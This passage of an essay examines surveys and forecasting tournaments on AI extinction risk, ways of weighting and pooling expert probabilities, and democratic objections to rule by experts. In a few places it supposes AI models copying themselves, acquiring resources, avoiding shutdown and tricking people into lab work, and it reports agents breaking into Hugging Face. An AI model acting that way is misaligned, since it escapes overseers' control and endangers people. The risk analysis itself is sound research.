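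A fair comparison merges the categories on both sides. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers named what people do with AI about twice as often as what AI might do by itself, however one draws the categories.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers about extinction in a series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The main question about extinction was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to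 Kestin and Soares, who based a question in their Harvard survey on this one.

The mean is so much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. If ten people answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 65%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 16%. A newspaper that reported only the mean would make the typical researcher sound about three times as worried as they are, while reporting only the median would hide the minority who expect disaster.

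The newest round was published in September 2026, although its 1,580 usable answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives its median as 10% and its mean as 18.3%. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

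Even the newest answers are old for this field, because they date from more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The questions differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but it would be surprising if opinion hadn't changed at all.

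### Can 3% and 5% both be right?

The UCL survey measured researchers' top worry about AI, while the AI Impacts surveys measured the probability they give to extinction, so the results can differ sharply without contradicting each other. Hardly anyone in the UCL survey named extinction, while the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave it a 5% or 10% chance. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation online may well name misinformation when allowed only one worry. If every researcher reasoned this way, the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction, and AI Impacts would find a median of 5%.

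The 2023 AI Impacts survey itself contains evidence for this. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, below inequality and biased decisions. The same survey produced both a 5% estimate for the chance of something like extinction and a list of worries much like UCL's.

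The answers are logically consistent but odd. A 5% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to about 415 million expected deaths, so anyone who weighed risks that way would rank extinction far above fake videos. Perhaps researchers expect extinction to be a long way off, or had disempowerment in mind rather than death, or perhaps many of them don't take their own 5% very seriously. Similarly, a quarter of American voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their two most important issues.

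### What the critics say

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several researchers' objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some made respondents assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill anyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has become increasingly concerned about AI.

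Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. For one, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and then rate the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The three versions of the extinction question did not require that assumption, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%.

Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, admits that it isn't clear what catastrophes respondents had in mind, and that some mentioned dangers other than extinction in their comments. She warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction", as many headlines did in January 2024, can mislead.

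The wording also affected the numbers. One version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so people should have given it a lower probability than AI advances in general. But 51% of those who saw this version gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who saw the general version. The four-point difference could be chance, but the figure should have gone down. Similarly, YouGov found that more people said they were concerned about human extinction when the question named nuclear weapons as a cause.

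Forecasts of when AI will match humans are even less consistent. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so these dates should be close together, but in the newest round they were still 56 years apart.

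AI Impacts mentions a more extreme example from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some participants read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated this result, and that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show which format better measures what people believe.

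### Who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey responded, and 10% responded in the newest round. Grace (2024) summarised the results in an internet forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and a reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey.

One can estimate how much this would matter. When asked to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the other 42% belonged to a group that was only half as likely to reply, the true share among all the researchers contacted would be

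58 ÷ (58 + 2 × 42) ≈ 41%.

So even if the bias were fairly strong, about two researchers in five would still take the danger seriously. Grace also gives reasons to think the bias was smaller than that. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who answered one question continued to the end. In reply to the complaint about funding, she points out that much of the money went on the payments to respondents, which were meant to reduce bias.

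Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure. But an estimate from someone who has barely thought about a question may be a non-attitude, even if that person has published at a leading AI conference. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

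The UCL survey is open to the same objection. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, counting only people whose answers the UCL team analysed, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. The UCL sample is larger and draws on a wider range of research, but about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, against about 14% for AI Impacts in 2023.

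Each team also published results that suited its leaning. AI Impacts took money from funders who worry about extinction, and Jack Stilgoe, the critic of extinction warnings whom Philip Ball cites, co-wrote the UCL survey. These leanings help to explain why AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction and the UCL team asked for a single greatest worry, but they don't make the results wrong.

### What weighting would change

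On benefits, expert weighting would make the overall view of AI more hopeful. If the experts in Pew's surveys counted for as much as the whole American public, the share expecting a good effect on the country would rise from 17% to

(56 + 17) ÷ 2 = 36.5%.

Conference speakers, master's students and German academics were all more positive about AI than the public, so the direction of the difference doesn't depend on selecting particular experts. Giving experts' views more weight would hardly change the demand for regulation, because experts and the public already agree on it.

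The ranking of risks depends more on who is asked. The UCL researchers worried mostly about misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose main concerns included lost jobs, the decline of democracy and AI companies' power over the governments that regulate them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specialists put dangerous capabilities among the most likely sources of severe harm.

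The choice of experts could raise or lower the overall estimate of extinction risk. Brauner and colleagues found that the German public considered the statement "AI will destroy humanity" more likely to come true than the academics did, so giving such academics more weight would reduce alarm. Among the surveys Grace and colleagues cite are one from 2019, in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and another in which forecasters with strong records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. People who work on AI safety often give much higher figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists expert estimates, including one of over 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The list defines experts broadly, as it also includes Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

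Relevant training doesn't settle the matter either. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could produce a virus capable of wiping out humanity. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in effect that a much cleverer system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. His reply addresses who would do the work, not how hard it is, so a listener can accept both points and still not know how likely such a virus is.

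An editor who wanted a single "expert view" on the risk of extinction could therefore print a figure below 1%, about 10% or above 80%, and truthfully attribute it to experts.

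## How can opinions be weighted by expertise?

An editor who doesn't want to choose between experts could average everyone's answers. With enough people, individual mistakes might cancel out, and nobody would have to decide who the experts were. Media attention would then help by leading more people to form opinions.

### When a bigger crowd helps

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* voters has the same chance *p* of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters,

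P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If *p* is above one half, the majority does better than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

If three voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. People can easily do worse than a coin toss when they share a misconception, such as the belief that an AI system would have to be conscious to be dangerous.

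Independence is even harder to come by. Suppose 21 of the 101 voters simply repeat what one news outlet tells them, and the outlet is right 55% of the time, like everyone else. When it is right, the majority almost always is too. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 voters must be right to outvote its followers, which happens only about 7% of the time. The majority's overall chance is therefore

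0.55 × 0.999 + 0.45 × 0.072 ≈ 58%.

When a fifth of the voters share one source, the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 58%. Many people first heard of a 10% risk of extinction from the same few posts in September 2026, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

An extension of the theorem also supports giving experts more weight. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that when independent voters differ in ability, the best rule gives each a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. An expert who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39 and a lay voter who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, so the expert counts for almost seven lay voters. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. The rule requires knowing how often each person is right, and nobody knows that about predictions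 of AI takeover.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

Most arguments about AI risk concern probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and there are several ways to combine those. The linear pool is a weighted average. If person *i* gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The median is the middle answer, or halfway between the middle two. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), then multiplies them:

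o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and p = o/(1 + o).

Suppose four people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The table shows what each rule gives with equal weights, and what happens if one person takes a more extreme view.

| Rule | Original answers | The 50% becomes 99% | The 0.4% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean) | 15.9% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
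| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 16.1% | 0.8% |

A very high answer pulls up the mean, as in the AI Impacts surveys, but the mean hardly changes when the lowest answer drops even further. The geometric mean responds strongly to extreme answers at both ends. If anyone answers exactly zero, as Yann LeCun effectively does, the result is zero whatever everybody else thinks. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the influence of cranks but also of a lone person who has noticed something important.

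Each rule suits a different view of the disagreement. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the four has the right model of the world but has no idea which, because the overall probability is then the average across the models. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks the four have different impressions of the same evidence. With the geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, if everyone learns the same new fact and updates correctly, it makes no difference whether they update before or after combining their answers.

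The choice of weights also affects the result. If the four people get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, the linear pool gives 8.1%. Reversing the weights raises this to 23.6%. With the geometric mean of odds, the same two sets of weights give 2.4% and 12.9%. The same four opinions can therefore produce results that differ almost tenfold, depending on the weights and the pooling method.

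New evidence could easily change the combined estimate less than the choice of averaging rule does. Suppose researchers discover something twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so that all four people double their odds. The geometric mean rises from 5.7% to 10.9%, a smaller change than switching to the ordinary mean would have made. Anyone who publishes a combined estimate should therefore choose the rule and the weights before seeing the answers, or at least print the results of several rules.

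### Cooke's classical model

Weights are easier to defend when they come from a test than when an organiser picks them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed such a test in the late 1980s, and engineers and scientists have since used it for problems such as the future of the polar ice sheets. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call it the classical model, or structured expert judgment, and explain that it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. It works like this:

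1. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers seed questions from their own field, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, recommend about ten.
2. For each quantity, experts usually give three numbers: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
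3. The organisers score each expert's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen.
4. They also score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.
5. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their scores.
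6. They combine the experts' answers to the real questions in a linear pool.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If *sᵢ* is the share that actually fell in interval *i*, and *qᵢ* the share that should have, the mismatch over N seed questions is

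I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/qᵢ),

and the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for such mismatches, exceeds 2N × I. In plain terms, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Two invented experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four intervals, which gives a score of 0.68. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have held nine, and the score is 0.002. Even if the second expert is twice as informative as the first, they get only about half of 1% of the weight, and a cut-off score of 0.05 would exclude them.

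Overconfidence of this kind is common. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and early 2015 were statistically accurate. All of these experts had been chosen for their credentials, so credentials are a poor substitute for testing experts' accuracy.

Weights based on performance beat equal weights in all but one of those 33 studies, but this comparison favors performance weights because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a fairer test, which sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. When researchers held back a fifth of the questions for checking, performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights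 were slightly better calibrated, so someone who mainly worries about being surprised by an extreme result has less reason to prefer Cooke's method.

### Substitutes for seed questions

Nobody can write proper seed questions about human extinction, because there are no past cases with known outcomes. The obvious substitutes are questions about AI that can be resolved within a year or two, such as what score the best model will get on a test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on a mathematics test and a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, it was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

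*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. It proposes a new kind of tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that Philip Tetlock co-founded, tested some of these ideas from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on existential risk, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. The 59 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

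Participants first made forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged these teams and had everyone debate and forecast again. In the last stage, participants could read another team's reasoning. Explanations that teammates found useful could win cash prizes.

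The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and the most accurate earned more. This rewards people for understanding the other side, though it measures how well they know others' opinions rather than how well they forecast the future.

Rose Hadshar gives these median forecasts in a summary she wrote with the institute. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

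| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Four months of debate did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts into agreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger said the superforecasters had started at 0.5% on extinction by 2100 and the AI experts at 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still nearly eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. News during those months could also have changed the experts' minds.

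Attrition makes even this modest movement hard to interpret. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore unusual even among specialists, and those who finished may have been even more so.

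Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants who shared their evidence looked for confirmation of their own views rather than moving closer together, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

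The tournament's format may partly explain its results. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over the 59 questions. He said many superforecasters assumed that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained that anonymous teammates were slow to reply.

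The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a smaller, structured project in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to try to find the source of their disagreement. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it, according to Karger, and he thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

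They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views together. The best one they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even that would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

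Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They agreed much more about the risk in the distant future. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics mostly expected the danger to come after 2100, so their figures for 2100 alone give the impression that they saw almost none.

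### Who was right so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of the 2022 forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated laypeople. This is good evidence for giving lay forecasts less weight, at least on questions like these. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events or slow trends.

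The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. This is a large improvement, and it did not require deciding whom to trust.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
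| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose a listener treats the two groups as rival theories and multiplies the experts' advantage on each question. The result favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four questions measured the same thing, which was how fast language models would improve, so the errors were not independent. Counting them as a single lesson, with the average advantage, gives odds of only about 2.8 to 1. In a linear pool of the two groups' figures for extinction by 2100, those odds would give

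(2.8 × 3% + 1 × 0.38%) ÷ 3.8 ≈ 2.3%,

compared with 1.7% for equal weights and just under 3% for odds of 65 to 1. The experts' better record is a reason to lean towards their estimate, but it is a record of predicting test scores.

Across all the resolved questions, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100. This limits what performance weights can do. For any set of weights that add up to 1,

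weighted mean = ordinary mean + n × Cov(w, p),

where Cov(w, p) is the covariance between people's weights and their estimates, a measure of whether the people with the larger weights also give the larger estimates. If accuracy sets the weights and has nothing to do with the estimates, the last term is close to zero. The organisers could go to the trouble of testing everybody and end up with much the same average as before.

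Reciprocal scores were associated with opinions about risk. Hadshar reports that the fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. That fifth consisted of only five people, so the result seems a weak reason to trust the lower figures. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they know one another well.

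Even when two groups disagree this much, the difference may not affect the decision at hand. Matt Clancy's *Returns to Science* report weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it leads to biological catastrophe. Karger notes that the report's results depend heavily on whose forecasts are used, and he advises trying both groups' forecasts. If a policy makes sense at both 0.38% and 3%, nobody needs to settle which is right. In the tournament, for example, both groups wanted to spend more of an extra $10,000 on AI than on any other danger, even though they disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI was.

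### A panel that keeps answering

A single tournament soon goes out of date, and this one ended a month before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which puts new questions every month to computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.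 In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts about AI's progress, so they seem to have changed their views since then.

The panel also makes forecasts that can be checked quickly, unlike those about extinction. Its members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, all three forecasts were almost certain to prove too low.

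After several years of this, the institute will have something close to a set of seed questions and will know which members tend to be right about AI in particular. If the members with the best records share a view on catastrophe, their agreement will be better evidence than the 2022 tournament could provide. If their views vary as much as everyone else's, giving them more weight will still change little.

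### The Delphi method

The tournament used teams and prizes to get people to persuade one another. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps participants apart and anonymous. They answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why. Anonymity is supposed to let people learn from an argument without deferring to whoever made it.

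*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the method to 24 kinds of AI risk. In the first round, in September 2025, participants gave ratings and explained them. In the later rounds, in October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers and the comments, with names removed, and could change their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

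Each expert rated a risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The organisers averaged the answers, so the published figures are a linear pool with equal weights. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If companies and governments made sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the first two figures fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

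These numbers are less frightening than they look next to the tournament's, because they used a much broader definition of "catastrophic". It included any event that caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, whereas a catastrophe in the tournament had to kill about 800 million people.

It is also impossible to work out from the answers how likely the experts thought *any* catastrophe was. If the 24 risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be about 21.5%, the figure for the largest. If they were independent, it would be at least

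1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

The organisers didn't ask for this overall probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The organisers counted a consensus on who was vulnerable or responsible when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts met this strict standard mostly at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They largely agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, should be mainly responsible for addressing the risks.

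The method produced less agreement about catastrophe. Experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and an average of such answers depends heavily on the most worried people, as in the example of the four forecasts. The organisers admit that the panel members were risk specialists without proven forecasting records, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more concerned than others in their field. Anonymity doesn't correct for who joined the panel, although it can stop a famous name from influencing the group.

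### Judgment by outsiders

Another approach is to let specialists argue and have someone else decide. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, soon known as the science court, for settling scientific disputes that bear on public policy. In 1976 a task force he led for the White House worked out how it might operate. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would say which it accepted. The two sides would then argue over the rest and cross-examine each other in front of judges, who would be capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the matter. The judges would publish what they thought the evidence supported and how uncertain it was, and leave policy to elected politicians.

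Nobody has fully tested the idea of a science court. The closest attempt came in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line that they feared would harm their health. The governor offered them a science court, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it should decide. The farmers also objected to the line's route and doubted that anyone needed it, and a ruling on health alone would not have addressed those objections.

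Yampolskiy proposes a similar role for juries of outside scientists, who would evaluate the evidence for a particular claim. He wants outsiders because AI safety researchers have biases, just as sceptics do. He also cites continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades, as a warning against letting a field's own majority decide.

Both proposals work best for narrow claims that evidence can settle. A jury could examine the records of an experiment and decide whether a model had tried to avoid being switched off or had only followed a badly worded instruction. It could also require each side to say which of the other's claims it accepts, which might narrow the dispute before the vote. A jury asked whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 10% would have only the forecasters' reasoning to examine, and the tournament suggests that most people don't change their minds even after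 months of hearing such reasoning.

Jurors without a prior opinion might be easier to persuade than the tournament's participants were, but they could also all be misled together. If 11 jurors each had a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and were independent, their majority would be right about 75% of the time. They would not be independent, though, because they would all have learned the subject from the same advocates. One misleading witness could mislead all 11, just as one news outlet could mislead its followers. To check for this, organisers could give the same claim to several juries, each with different advocates, and see whether they reached the same verdict.

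## Which questions about AI risk belong to the public?

Suppose scientists established, and everyone accepted, that advanced AI had a 1% chance of causing human extinction and a good chance of curing most cancers. People could still disagree about what to do. A woman with an untreatable tumour might want AI companies to hurry, while her daughter, who has just had a baby, might want them to stop. No expert could correct either of them, because how much danger to accept for a given benefit is a question of values.

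The democratic objection to giving experts' opinions more weight starts from this kind of disagreement. Everyone would bear the risk, including people who never use AI, so everyone can claim a say in whether to take it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that political decisions can be better or worse, and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority, meaning the moral power to require or forbid things by command. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

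Estlund agrees that it would be stupid to put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote, but he argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Expertise can't provide one when people reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If one religion is true, its followers know something important about how everyone should live, but that doesn't entitle them to rule people who doubt it. For Estlund, a justification of political power has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious views but includes some mistaken ones.

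By this standard, a government couldn't hand the decision about AI to safety researchers on the grounds that they know best, even if they do. Many people who are neither crazy nor vicious trust engineers like Yann LeCun instead. A government that deferred to the engineers would face the same objection from people who trust the safety researchers.

Estlund thinks ignorance can do harm. Deciding laws by coin toss would give everyone an equal chance of influencing them, because nobody would have any, but nobody would accept laws made that way. His model is the jury trial, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, though an expert panel might do better still.

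This objection only partly refutes Roman Yampolskiy's argument. Estlund lets people form opinions from whatever sources they think best, so they can believe safety researchers about the danger. But the fact that safety researchers understand the risk best isn't enough to conclude that they should decide whether we take it.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in an online debate that majorities are bosses too. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed, adding that his question wasn't rhetorical, because some bosses can answer it. But he sees a difference in how power is shared. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he says that majority rule doesn't permanently place some people under certain others. Landa and Pevnick object that this defends direct democracy better than representative democracy. That matters for AI because elected politicians and the regulators they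 appoint will make most of the decisions.

### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan asks what entitles ignorant voters to rule others. A vote gives each person a small share of power over everyone else, and he thinks nobody should have to submit to power that people exercise incompetently.

Brennan imagines three juries. One ignores the trial, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that enforcing their verdicts would be unjust even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Like juries, voters impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan would limit voting to citizens who show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam in basic social science and knowledge of the candidates. He calls this a moderate form of epistocracy,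 or rule by the knowledgeable.

Brennan's argument avoids Estlund's fallacy because he only needs to show that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. The argument has some force for AI, since a majority that ignored the evidence could impose a catastrophe on everyone else or deprive them of a cure.

The best reply is what Estlund calls the demographic objection, that the people who pass the exam may share some bias that outweighs their extra knowledge. Researchers can correct for the biases they know about, but Estlund wrote in Cato Unbound (2006) that citizens could reasonably suspect there were others. Some evidence supports this suspicion in the case of AI. About three quarters of the experts in Pew's survey were men, and the men were much more hopeful than the women. Technology students were also more comfortable with risk than the public.

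Brennan admits that reasonable people could reject any exam, and that his system would therefore be unjust too. He thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote and would probably produce better policies. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* replies that his system would have the same injustices as the one it replaces. An exam on AI would be especially hard to write, since LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree about the correct answers.

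Brennan's jury analogy also suggests a different remedy. Courts get tolerable verdicts from lay people by picking jurors at random, removing those who are obviously biased and making the rest listen to the evidence. No country could do that with its whole electorate, but it could with a few hundred people.

### How much evidence is enough?

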